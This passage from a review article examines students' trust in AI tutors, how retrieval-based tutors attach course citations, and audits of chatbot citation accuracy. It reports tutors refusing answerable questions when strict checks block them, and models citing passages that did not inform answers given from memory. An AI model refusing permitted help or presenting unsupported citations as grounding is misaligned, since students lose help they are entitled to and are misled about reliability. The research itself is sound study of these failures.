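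The workshops raised pupils' ratings of their own understanding of hallucination. Even so, middle school pupils set their chatbots' confidence at an average of 2.62 out of 3, compared with 2.29 for high school pupils, who preferred more transparency. The two age groups attended different programmes, so age may not explain the difference.

### When trust and reliance part

The programming experiment found no connection between students' trust in AI beforehand and their later reliance on it. Pal and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students and argue that trust and reliance are even more separate than that. The students used AI heavily despite doubting its accuracy. They trusted teaching assistants and instructors, who know the subject and where learners struggle, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. "I don't want to bother them", one said. Another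 knew that AI makes mistakes but valued being able to use it "without anyone judging me".

Pal and colleagues conclude that students base trust on competence and reliability, but choose where to get help based on availability and the social downsides of asking. If so, better evidence for an AI tutor's answers could raise trust without changing how often students use it. Participants thought citations would make them more willing to trust AI over human experts, but they were predicting their own reactions.

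Eight interviews cannot show how common this combination of attitudes is. Even if the eight students had been chosen at random and all had shown the full pattern, the true share could be as low as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers instead recruited them from one discipline, through class forums and referrals. The interviews also covered only what the students said they preferred, not how they behaved over a term.

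In this study, Pal and colleagues use "reliance" mostly to describe whom students turn to, which differs from whether they act on the answer. A student who often asks a chatbot questions, doubts the replies and checks them in a textbook uses AI heavily without relying on it in the stricter sense of acting on its answers. Such students can use AI a great deal and still have little trust in it.

Larger studies support parts of the account. In the UK undergraduate poll described earlier, nearly all students used AI, including many who were less willing to because of hallucinations. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, cite Henderson and colleagues, whose study showed that university students found both AI and teacher feedback helpful but trusted the teachers' feedback much more. In their own study of 27 introductory programming students, some felt pressure with a human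 tutor to avoid mistakes and not ask too many questions, while others saw a human's presence as a reason to work harder.

In Dan's survey of 44 online computing students, doubts did seem to limit use. On most academic tasks, students let AI do less than they wanted it to, partly because they worried about errors and accountability. Like the interviews, the survey relied on students' own reports, so neither can show whether a doubtful student goes on to adopt a wrong answer. The programming experiment had only 50 participants, but it observed that decision and so offers better evidence on reliance in the strict sense.

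### Whether students abandon a tutor that errs

Older research suggests that students would quickly give up on an AI tutor that makes mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. In one task, the forecasts were of business students' performance. Before choosing, participants saw how well the model, the human, both or neither had done. Those who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They more easily forgave similar or larger errors by a person, and tended to believe that people learn from mistakes better than models do.

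Students' continued use of AI doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of those experiments, because most students face a different choice. Participants could have the human's forecast as easily as the model's. A student working at two in the morning has no human tutor to switch to, and one who fears embarrassment has to risk it to ask a tutor in the daytime. Students could be averse to AI, in the sense of preferring an equally convenient human, and still use it every day.

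The earlier participants also learned the correct outcomes, so they knew about every error. Most learners in the planted-error study never noticed the errors they were given, so those errors could not have put them off. This may explain why heavy use continues despite so many mistakes, and it is a less reassuring explanation than tolerance or good judgment.

The students in Deutsch and Oca's study rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, which resembles an aversion to AI. But the study included no human solutions for comparison, so the students might have been just as wary of a classmate's work.

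Vu and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. Their 27 students had two text-based sessions explaining what pieces of Python code do, one with a tutor they believed to be human and one with a supposed AI. The same person wrote the replies in both. Students rated both tutors favourably and reported few consistent differences in the instructional value of the feedback, so the AI label alone did little to lower their opinion of the help. But the researchers did not plant mistakes, so the study did not test whether students forgive an error more readily in a human. A firmer test would have a tutor labelled as human and one labelled as AI make the same error, keep both equally easy to reach, and record which one students asked next.

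## How tutors attach sources, and what the links are expected to do

A link helps a student check an answer only if the course tutor finds the right passage, describes it accurately and points to it. These steps are separate, and any of them can go wrong even when the link opens.

### One question, from textbook to linked answer

Suppose a student asks, "Why does BFS guarantee shortest path?" Jain, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), who built a tutor for algorithm problems called KITE, give this sample question in *Retrieval-Augmented Tutoring for Algorithm Tracing and Problem-Solving in AI Education*. Breadth-first search (BFS) explores a network one layer at a time, so it reaches each point in the fewest possible steps. That route is guaranteed to be the shortest in total length only if every step has the same length. In this example, the course textbook explains the idea in one paragraph and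 gives the condition in the next.

Before the student asks anything, KITE extracts the text of the course PDFs page by page, removes repeated headers and footers, and splits the rest into chunks of about 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. Each chunk repeats the end of the previous one, so a split is less likely to cut a point in half. But the claim about BFS and its condition can still end up in different chunks.

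The best chunk size varies by subject. *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding* (Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the course platform Moodle that gave the best results with chunks of 512 characters in technical subjects but needed 1,000 in the humanities.

A tutor that shows links must record where each chunk of text came from. *Textbook-Embedded Virtual Teaching Assistant That Answers CS1 Questions With Verifiable Citations* (Han and Emara, 2026) describes a tutor that stores the chapter and section with every chunk of an introductory programming textbook. If this label is wrong, every link to that chunk will be wrong.

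The next step is indexing. A model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (3,072 in KITE) that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The index goes out of date if a lecturer corrects a slide and nobody reprocesses it. The tutor could then give the old answer and cite the old slide, which would support it.

When a question arrives, KITE converts it into an embedding and compares it with every chunk using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. KITE keeps the 50 closest chunks and rescores them, giving 70% of the weight to similarity and 30% to keyword matches, which help with exact terms such as "BFS". It then penalizes chunks that repeat each other, and a second model reads the question together with each remaining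 chunk to rank them more precisely. Official course materials get a bonus if they already score well. The top eight chunks go to the language model that writes the answer.

Plain embedding search, which looks for text similar to the question, often misses the type of passage a student needs. Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, tested it on 195 questions that 24 students had asked during a French database course. The type of passage the instructor considered necessary appeared among the top 15 results for 62.6% of the questions. The rate was 89.1% when students wanted a definition, 58.2% when they wanted an explanation, and only 14.3% when they wanted a comparison. A comparison describes how two concepts relate, which a search for similar text captures poorly.

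If the student follows up with "Can you explain more?", the message's embedding contains nothing about BFS. The course tutor in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) therefore uses the conversation to rewrite such messages as complete questions before searching. If the rewritten question is about the wrong topic, the tutor will retrieve and cite passages about something the student didn't ask about.

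The language model then receives the question, the retrieved chunks and instructions for using them. KITE instructs OpenAI's GPT-5 to prioritize the course materials and avoid adding anything they do not support. The model can still add claims from its training or misstate a passage it was given. For example, it might write that BFS always finds the lowest-cost route, even when the retrieved passage includes the condition about equal costs.

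In *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, Shapiro and Lindemann (2026) saw this kind of error while testing a possible replacement model for CourseChat, their tutor at the University of Lethbridge. The model had to quote its evidence word for word, and software checked that the quotations were real. One answer passed this check even though it presented a conditional benefit of holding cash as guaranteed.

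Finally, the tutor attaches the citation. Han and Emara's model returns the chapter and section names along with its answer, and the textbook's interface turns them into links. In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026) give every block of a biology textbook an identifier, and the model inserts that identifier after each claim the block supports. Software replaces the identifier with an icon that opens the right page and highlights the passage for a few seconds. The model can still insert the wrong identifier, or attach the right one to a sentence that the passage only partly supports.

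Shapiro and Lindemann checked CourseChat's answers to ten questions chosen to diagnose its problems. Three answers were sound, one was partly supported, and two contradicted their sources. In the other four cases, the search missed passages that were in the collection. Every link led to a real passage, so testing whether links open reveals very little about the answers. Ten hand-picked questions cannot give an error rate.

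### Citations added after the answer

Retrieving course material and linking to it are separate design choices. Jain and colleagues describe how KITE retrieves passages but don't mention citations that students can open. A chatbot can also write an answer without sources and add links afterwards.

For an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) took answers from ChatGPT, shortened them to three sentences if necessary, and entered each answer into Google. They used the top result, or the top five, as the answer's citations. These pages could not have influenced the answer because ChatGPT had already written it.

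Google's Gemini has had a similar feature. An earlier Google help page described a button that searched the web for content similar to, or different from, statements in an answer. It warned that a linked page was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". The current page, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, says only that links "may include content that is related to parts of Gemini's response". A student who believes the answer came from the linked page is therefore assuming more than Google claims.

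*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) uses "post-hoc" for any method that adds citations to an existing text. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), having the model cite as it writes is faster because it takes a single pass, but it depends on the model following the required format. Tracing sources afterwards works with models not trained to cite, but requires extra computation.

Even a citation that the model writes along with its answer may point to a passage it did not use. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took facts, such as dates, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced them in the passages with false ones, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it was answering from memory.

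Across six openly available models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of these claims, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. The rates depend on the size of the change. In the largest model, the rate was 13.3% when the researchers moved dates by 18 to 40 years and 8.5% when they moved them by 2 to 5 years. All six models are small by current standards, but the one with the highest rate, Llama 3.1 8B, is also the model behind CourseChat. However, the test questions covered general knowledge, and a model may remember less about a particular course.

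Abbas and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage implies the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. They argue that a passage cannot confirm a remembered claim just by agreeing with it. That seems too strong, because if a student wants to know whether BFS finds the shortest path, a textbook paragraph that says it does is good evidence, however the tutor found it.

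Faithfulness matters more when a student uses links to judge the tutor itself. Several supporting passages suggest that the tutor works from the course materials, but it may be answering from memory, and its next answer may have no passage to support it. Searching for sources that agree with an answer is also riskier on the open web than in a textbook, because somebody has probably published a page that supports almost any common mistake.

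### What the student sees

A link can open anything from a whole chapter to a single sentence. Han and Emara's links lead to a section of the textbook, where the student still has to find the relevant lines. Taneja and colleagues use highlighting, which removes most of that work. Ostrowska and colleagues' Source Reader lets students expand an answer to see page numbers and the fragments it is based on without leaving the conversation. This is quick, but a fragment can leave out what comes next. A student who saw only the textbook's first paragraph on BFS would find it consistent with the tutor's mistake.

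CourseChat puts its excerpts on cards that stay closed until the student clicks a citation. It also shows a relevance score, which measures how well the passage matches the question. Shapiro and Lindemann stress that the score is not the probability that the answer is correct, but a student could easily read it that way.

Other tutors link to moments in recorded lectures. Jacobs and Jaschke (2024), in *Leveraging Lecture Content for Improved Feedback*, transcribed the recordings of a programming course for a tutor called Tutor Kai and stored a start time with each chunk of the transcript. The tutor's feedback on a student's code has footnotes that open the video at the relevant point. Students can hear the lecturer's explanation and see what was on the screen, but listening takes longer than reading a highlighted sentence. The feedback also took about 18 seconds to start appearing, compared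 with one or two seconds without lecture links, because the system first had to identify which concepts to search for.

Alan, an AI tutor for a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto, uses slides, lab handouts, lecture transcripts and course websites as sources (Seshadri, Berrachid and colleagues, *Alan*, 2026). Its answers have clickable citations in the text and a list of documents at the end. Students can also switch to a search mode to explore the materials directly.

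Open web links, like Gemini's, cover far more subjects than any course collection, but the student has to judge both whether the page supports the answer and whether the page is reliable. With course materials, a lecturer has already judged reliability, at least in principle.

Some tutors decline to answer when they find no suitable passage. Brisson and colleagues' assistant explains what it covers and invites the student to rephrase the question. The researchers prefer this to a wrong answer because students can try again after a refusal but may not notice an error.

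A refusal can also mislead students if they conclude that the course does not cover the topic. In tests of CourseChat with 400 messages across five courses, the search found no match 93 times. Twelve of these were intended refusals and 15 were follow-ups to quiz questions. The other 66 involved 24 topics. When Shapiro and Lindemann searched for those topics in cleaner wording, they found material on 19.

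Jayaweera and Dorr (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a tutor that tries to avoid giving answers at all. It points students in a language processing course to textbook excerpts, project notebooks and timestamps in lecture transcripts, and encourages them to work out the answer from there. They trained its search to favour passages that help students understand a concept over those that only share its keywords. For the question about BFS, such a tutor would send the student to the textbook's explanation and perhaps suggest looking for the condition.

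This design makes reading the source part of getting help, so students don't have to become suspicious before they check it. BLADE still writes text around the passages, so it could describe them wrongly, and it could also choose the wrong ones. For comparison, Taneja and colleagues built an even simpler version, a search tool that highlights up to ten results in the textbook and writes nothing. It cannot invent an explanation, but students must connect the results themselves.

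### What designers claim

Ostrowska and colleagues report a faithfulness score of 0.97 for their Moodle assistant in technical subjects, which means that a language model acting as judge found 97% of the statements in its answers supported by the retrieved passages. If errors were independent, an answer with ten statements would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. These measurements do not support their description of the assistant as delivering "high-quality, hallucination-free education", and they list systems "fully free from hallucination" as a subject for future research.

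This faithfulness score also differs from what Abbas and colleagues mean by a faithful citation. The score measures how well the answer matches whatever the search returned, so an answer based on an outdated slide could score perfectly.

Seshadri and colleagues write that Alan generates answers "solely from instructor-approved materials", and they list building "student trust through transparency" among its goals. The model can still draw on its training, so "solely" describes what Alan is meant to do better than how it works. Transparency might also lower trust, and it should if the links show students that the tutor is often wrong.

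Han and Emara's claim of "verifiable citations" is easier to defend. A teaching assistant judged the references correct in 89% of cases, and a student who opens an incorrect one can discover the problem. But "verifiable" means only that someone can check the answer, and readers may think somebody already has. Shapiro and Lindemann are more careful, writing that controlling the evidence "does not make the generated answer automatically correct". They treat finding a source, linking to it and explaining it accurately as separate things to test.

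### Links as a means of checking and as a signal

Designers expect links to help partly by letting students open the source and compare it with the answer, so that their trust better matches how accurate the tutor is. This works only if the passage is relevant and the student can understand it.

Under the signal theory, a link makes an answer look credible whether or not anyone opens it. Students may reason that a tutor would not cite a source that contradicted its answer, or they may associate citations with careful writing. The unopened links in the earlier example of 100 answers worked this way.

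Ding and colleagues connect these ideas to two older theories. They take from the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) the view that trust is the absence of monitoring. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car and does not watch the repair. This view suggests that being able to check a chatbot's answer makes people trust it more, but that people who actually check trust it less.

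If trusting a tutor means not monitoring it, links have fully restored trust once students stop opening them, but the links then no longer help students catch errors.

A student could partly avoid the difficulty by checking answers for a while and then stopping. If a tutor is wrong one time in five, a student who carefully checks ten answers has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. The checks give the student a rough idea of how far to trust the tutor in general, but they don't show which later answers are wrong.

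The other theory is social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle that people look to what others do when deciding what to do. Ding and colleagues suggest that a citation works as an endorsement, because it seems to show that somebody else supports the answer. With an AI tutor, this impression is often mistaken, because the lecturer who wrote the cited slide has probably never seen the answer.

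Researchers can distinguish the two theories by attaching irrelevant links to some answers. If links raise trust only when students check them, irrelevant links should not raise trust, and should lower it among students who open them. If links work as signals, irrelevant links should raise trust as long as students don't open them. Both effects can occur in the same student, who may check one answer and be reassured by an unopened link on the next.

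### How much checking is enough

Suppose a tutor gives a student 20 wrong answers, and without links the student accepts 12 of them (60%). After the designer adds links, the chance that the student accepts a wrong answer falls to 25% if the student checks it. But the links also reassure the student, who now accepts 70% of the wrong answers left unchecked.

Suppose the student checks 10% of the answers, close to the rate at which participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment even hovered over a citation. On average, the student accepts 0.5 of the 2 wrong answers checked and 12.6 of the 18 left unchecked, for a total of 13.1, so the links have increased the number of errors the student accepts.

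If the student checks a share c of the answers, the number of accepted errors is 20 × [0.25c + 0.70(1 − c)], which simplifies to 14 − 9c. This falls below the original 12 only when c is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. The break-even point depends on how strongly the links reassure the student and how well checking works:

| Wrong answers accepted when unchecked | Wrong answers accepted after a check | Share the student must check to break even |
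|---|---|---|
| 60% (no reassurance) | 25% | 0% |
| 70% | 25% | 22% |
| 80% | 25% | 36% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 100% |

In the last row, checking catches so few errors that even a student who opens every link ends up no better off than before. This could happen if the passages are too difficult or the links often lead to the wrong place. A highlighted sentence should make checking both quicker and more effective.

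The calculation assumes that the student checks answers at random, but students are more likely to check the ones they already doubt. Suppose the reassured student finds 14 of the 20 wrong answers convincing and doubts the other 6. If the student checks two of the doubtful answers and rejects the other four, the student still accepts all 14 convincing errors. A quarter of checked errors also pass, so the two checks raise the expected total to 14.5. To catch any of the 14 convincing errors, the student would have to open links on answers that seem right.

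## Audits of how often answers are wrong and whether the sources support them

Checking the links in convincing answers is worth the effort only if some of those answers are wrong and readers can use the linked pages to find the errors. Audits from late 2025 and 2026 show that error rates vary greatly with the task. Chatbots that search the web now rarely invent web addresses, but many of their links still lead to real pages that do not support the claim.

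### How often current systems give wrong answers

AI tutors' error rates vary, even within a subject. In Deutsch and Oca's physics tests, GPT-5.1 made errors far more often in electricity and magnetism than in mechanics. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six commercial models on questions about the news. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5 85.0%, although GPT-5 cited sources more often. Across the six models, citation frequency had no significant correlation with accuracy, but with so few models, only a very strong correlation would be detectable.

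The lowest error rate comes from a maths trial in five UK secondary schools, which Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted messages to pupils aged 13 to 15, and human tutors approved or changed each one before sending it. The tutors later reviewed the 926 messages they had changed and found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. The count excludes any errors the tutors had approved by mistake. LearnLM also had an easier task than most AI tutors because it was given the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, and was told to ask guiding questions, which contain few claims that could be false.

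Searching the web usually makes answers more accurate, but not always. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models released between February and May 2026 on the same 1,000 user prompts. A judging model scored the answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. On the prompts that led GPT-5.3-chat to search, it averaged 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash improved by similar amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts and scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41). These scores are rough, since human raters' scores were within one point of the judging model's only 67% to 77% of the time.

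Students are therefore right to expect some errors, but how much they should trust an answer depends on the task. A hint from a tutor that already has the solution deserves more trust than a full solution to an unfamiliar physics problem.

### Two measures of citation quality

Researchers usually score citations in two ways, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations.

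Suppose a tutor's answer makes five claims and has four links. Two links follow the first claim and one follows the second, and each of these links supports its claim. The fourth link follows the third claim but opens a page that discusses the same topic but doesn't support the claim. The last two claims have no links. Three of the four links support their claims, so precision is 75%. Two of the five claims have full support, so recall is 40%.

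Removing the bad link would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 40%, so a designer could advertise perfect citations for an answer that is mostly unsupported. A student can use precision to judge how likely a link is to support its claim and recall to judge how much of the answer the links support, but neither measures whether the claims are true.

### Dead links and invented addresses

In early 2025, some AI search tools often gave links that did not work. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37%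 for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3's 200 responses included 154 citations that led to error pages.

The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. ChatGPT still misidentified 134 articles, and only 15 of its 200 responses indicated any doubt. But finding the source of a quotation is a different task from answering a study question, and the researchers ran each query only once. The tools have also changed since then, so the 60% figure is not a current error rate.

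A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because the model invented the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted those with no saved copy as invented. Across ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Some of the addresses counted as invented may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved.

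Google's deep research agent, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's equivalent was 3.5%, so long reports do not have to contain many invented links.

Failure rates also vary by subject. In a separate test of three models, covering 168,021 links, Rao and colleagues found that 5.4% of links failed in business and 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, so a medical student could reasonably trust its links less than a mathematics student does.

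Amani and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of cited web addresses were invented, both in their tests of 2026 models and in conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. This rate is lower than the one Rao and colleagues found, but the two studies used different questions, so better models may not explain the whole difference.

Designers can fix most failed links automatically. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether an address works and let them correct their answers. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept giving addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its links still failed.

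Even a link to an excellent source can stop working. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, describe a model that cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at a web address that had been taken down months earlier. A student who clicked the link would have seen the same kind of error page that an invented address produces.

### Invented references and incomplete searches

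Students' complaints about fake references are well founded, at least for older models that wrote references from memory. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short papers like those expected in first-year writing courses. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, report that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations in that study were invented, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

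In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on three mental disorders. They searched for all 176 citations in several databases and found that 35 (19.9%) were invented. Another 64 referred to real works but contained errors. The model invented 6% of its citations on major depression, but nearly 30% on each of the two less-studied disorders, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. A student who tests a chatbot on a familiar topic may therefore overestimate how reliable its references are on an obscure one.

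Many of the invented references came with a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to a publication. Of these 33 DOIs, 21 opened a real but unrelated article. Such a link would pass an automatic check for broken links, and could also satisfy a student who sees a journal's page and doesn't compare the titles.

Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations fell by 33.9% between two generations of OpenAI models but rose by 8.0% between two generations of Anthropic's. It also reports that 88.9% of the citations that a model gave repeatedly were accurate, as were 95.6% of those that at least three models agreed on. This gives some support for repeating a question to check an answer, as some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students do, although a model can also repeat an error, as GPT-5.1 did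 in physics.

A literature search can be poor even when its references are correct. Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested four AI tools that students can easily use. They tried plain-language requests and Boolean queries, which combine search terms with words such as AND and OR. They ran the Boolean queries in the academic database Scopus. They checked up to 20 results per run to see whether each had a DOI, whether the DOI worked and whether the publication details were right. They also repeated the searches and compared the results with a librarian's list.

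Across 16 runs, plain-language requests often returned too few results, and those results had recurring errors and overlapped little with the librarian's list. Boolean queries produced more results that could be checked, but the lists still changed from run to run. A student who checked every reference would therefore know that the papers exist, but not whether the tool had missed the most important ones.

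### Real pages that do not support the claim

A working link to a relevant page is the most deceptive kind of bad citation. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research a set of 130 questions and write reports with links. Software tested whether each link opened, and a judging model decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Five of the models had these results:

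| Model | Links that opened | Pages on the right topic | Pages that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column may make the links look worse than they are. When a passage ended with a link, the software also attached that link to every earlier sentence in the passage that had none. Some links therefore failed because they didn't support claims they may never have been meant to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

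Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less reliable when two models were allowed to search more. As the limit on search tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still opened and led to relevant pages. If the same holds for study questions, each link in a long research report needs more checking than one in a short answer, even though the report's many sources make it look more thorough.

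Seo and colleagues found a lower failure rate in a much larger sample. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten models and examined 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of them, the answer misrepresented the source or made a claim that was not in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across the models. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all, so a student who read the cited page could often tell whether it supported the answer.

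Measured citation accuracy can depend as much on how strictly researchers define support as on which model they test. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real sources in answers to unsolved biomedical questions, written by three openly available models. It found that 37.4% fully supported the claim and another 46.7% partly supported it, so citation precision is 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support is enough. The remaining 15.9% were to the wrong paper, although a second judging model put that share at 10.6%. Few students ask their tutors unsolved research questions, so these rates may not apply to ordinary coursework.

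Using a measure closer to recall, Amani and colleagues found that only 30% to 46% of claims were supported by the citation immediately after them. Other claims were supported by another link in the same answer or by a page that the model had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the model had cited or found. A student who finds no support in the nearest link may therefore reject a claim that another link supports.

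Citation support was still a useful sign of accuracy. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the nearest citation averaged a factuality score of 3.47, compared with 2.84 for claims without an identifiable source.

### Unsuitable and mistaken sources

An answer can represent its source faithfully and still mislead if the source is poor. Seo and colleagues judged whether each type of source suited the question. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. They rated 27.1% of citations unsuitable. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of cases. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misrepresented its sources less often (12.3%).

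Models can give the same answer but differ in the quality of their citations. On a medical question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. None of the Anthropic models' citations on that question misrepresented their source, compared with 80% to 100% of those from Perplexity's and Google's models.

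These ratings are based on the type of source, not the accuracy of the page cited. The 27.1% is therefore not the share of cited pages with errors, since a blog can be right and an official page can be out of date.

Course materials largely avoid the problem of unsuitable sources because a lecturer has chosen them. They can still contain mistakes, and a tutor's copy can add more. CourseChat, the business tutor, uses some scanned textbooks, and Shapiro and Lindemann warn that the numbers in scanned tables and formulas need a separate check. If a number was misread during scanning, the tutor could quote its own copy exactly and still be wrong. A student would have to open the original page to see the difference.

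### Tutors that cite course material

Audits of tutors that cite lecture slides and textbooks are much smaller than audits of web search. The most detailed is Shapiro and Lindemann's test of CourseChat, which found three sound answers out of ten. Han and Emara's programming tutor did better when a teaching assistant checked its references.

CourseChat's results also depended heavily on the type of test. The model behind it passed all 12 automatic checks in each of two rounds, but these covered only keywords and citations. When reviewers compared answers with the sources, they found incorrect accounting claims and an equation attributed to an exercise that did not contain it. Shapiro and Lindemann also tried software meant to detect contradictions between an answer and its source. It missed both of the errors they most wanted it to catch, although it caught simplified versions of some errors.

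Stricter checks can also block good answers. When Shapiro and Lindemann tried the possible replacement model on 12 test cases, the software that checked its quotations withheld three answers. Two of the three questions could not be answered from the sources, but the third could. Designers who want fewer unsupported claims may have to accept more unnecessary refusals.

A tutor with a fixed collection can largely eliminate dead links and invented references, as CourseChat did, but it can still misread a slide or choose the wrong one. CourseChat runs on a small model, and a stronger model may make fewer of these errors. Without a larger audit, students cannot assume that a link to a lecture slide supports the answer more often than a web link does.

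### What students could notice

Students can spot some of these failures at a glance and others only by reading the source. Hovering over a link usually shows its address and sometimes a title.

| Failure | Hovering | Opening the link | Reading the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead link | Rarely | Yes, from the error page | Not possible |
| Invented web address | Rarely, because it can look plausible | Usually, from the error page | Not possible |
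| Invented reference with a working DOI | Rarely | Yes, if the student compares the titles | Yes |
| Real page on the wrong topic | Sometimes, from the title | Usually | Yes |
| Relevant page that does not support the claim | No | No | Yes, by comparing it with the claim |
| Unsuitable source | Often, from the site's name | Usually | Yes |
| Suitable source that is wrong | No | No | Only with other knowledge or another source |

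An error page alone does not show whether the tutor invented the address or the page was later removed. Only an invented address is a good reason to distrust the tutor's other links. A student could look up the address in the Wayback Machine, as Rao and colleagues did, but few are likely to do so.

Opening GPT-5.4's links without reading them would tell a student little about whether they support its claims. Onweller and colleagues report that every link opened, but 52.3% of the citations did not support their claims. Only 6.3% of the citations led to a page on the wrong topic, which a student might notice at a glance. The student would have to read the page to catch the other 46%, which make up nearly nine in ten of the unsupported citations.

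## Experiments that measure stated trust

Readers can catch most unsupported citations only by reading the cited page, so it matters whether links make people trust an answer before they read that page. Two randomized experiments from March 2024 measured this with ratings. In both, people trusted answers slightly more when they had links, but the results differ on whether bad links lower trust.

### Answers with zero, one or five citations

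Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and received short answers from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones, with addresses taken from other participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust on a slider from 1 to 10.

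Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The gains of 0.37 and 0.44 points over uncited answers were statistically significant, but the difference between one citation and five was not. Ding and colleagues suggest that one well-chosen source may be enough to reassure people. Answers to factual questions were rated 0.37 points higher than answers to other questions, a difference about as large as the effect of citations.

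The participants rated even uncited answers at nearly 8 out of 10, so they had little distrust to overcome. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so the ratings cannot show whether citations made people trust right answers more than wrong ones.

The citations that Ding and colleagues call valid were search results they attached after ChatGPT wrote each answer. These pages were probably on the right subject, but the researchers did not check whether they supported the answer. The experiment therefore compared related pages with unrelated ones, rather than citations that support an answer with citations that don't.

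### Whether random citations raised trust

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues describe the increase in trust as "a result that held true even when the citations were random", but they report no comparison that tests this directly. Using a regression that adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, they estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random citations reduced that gain by 0.27. Taken at face value, these estimates place trust in answers with random citations about 0.13 points above trust in uncited answers, a small gap given that each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09.

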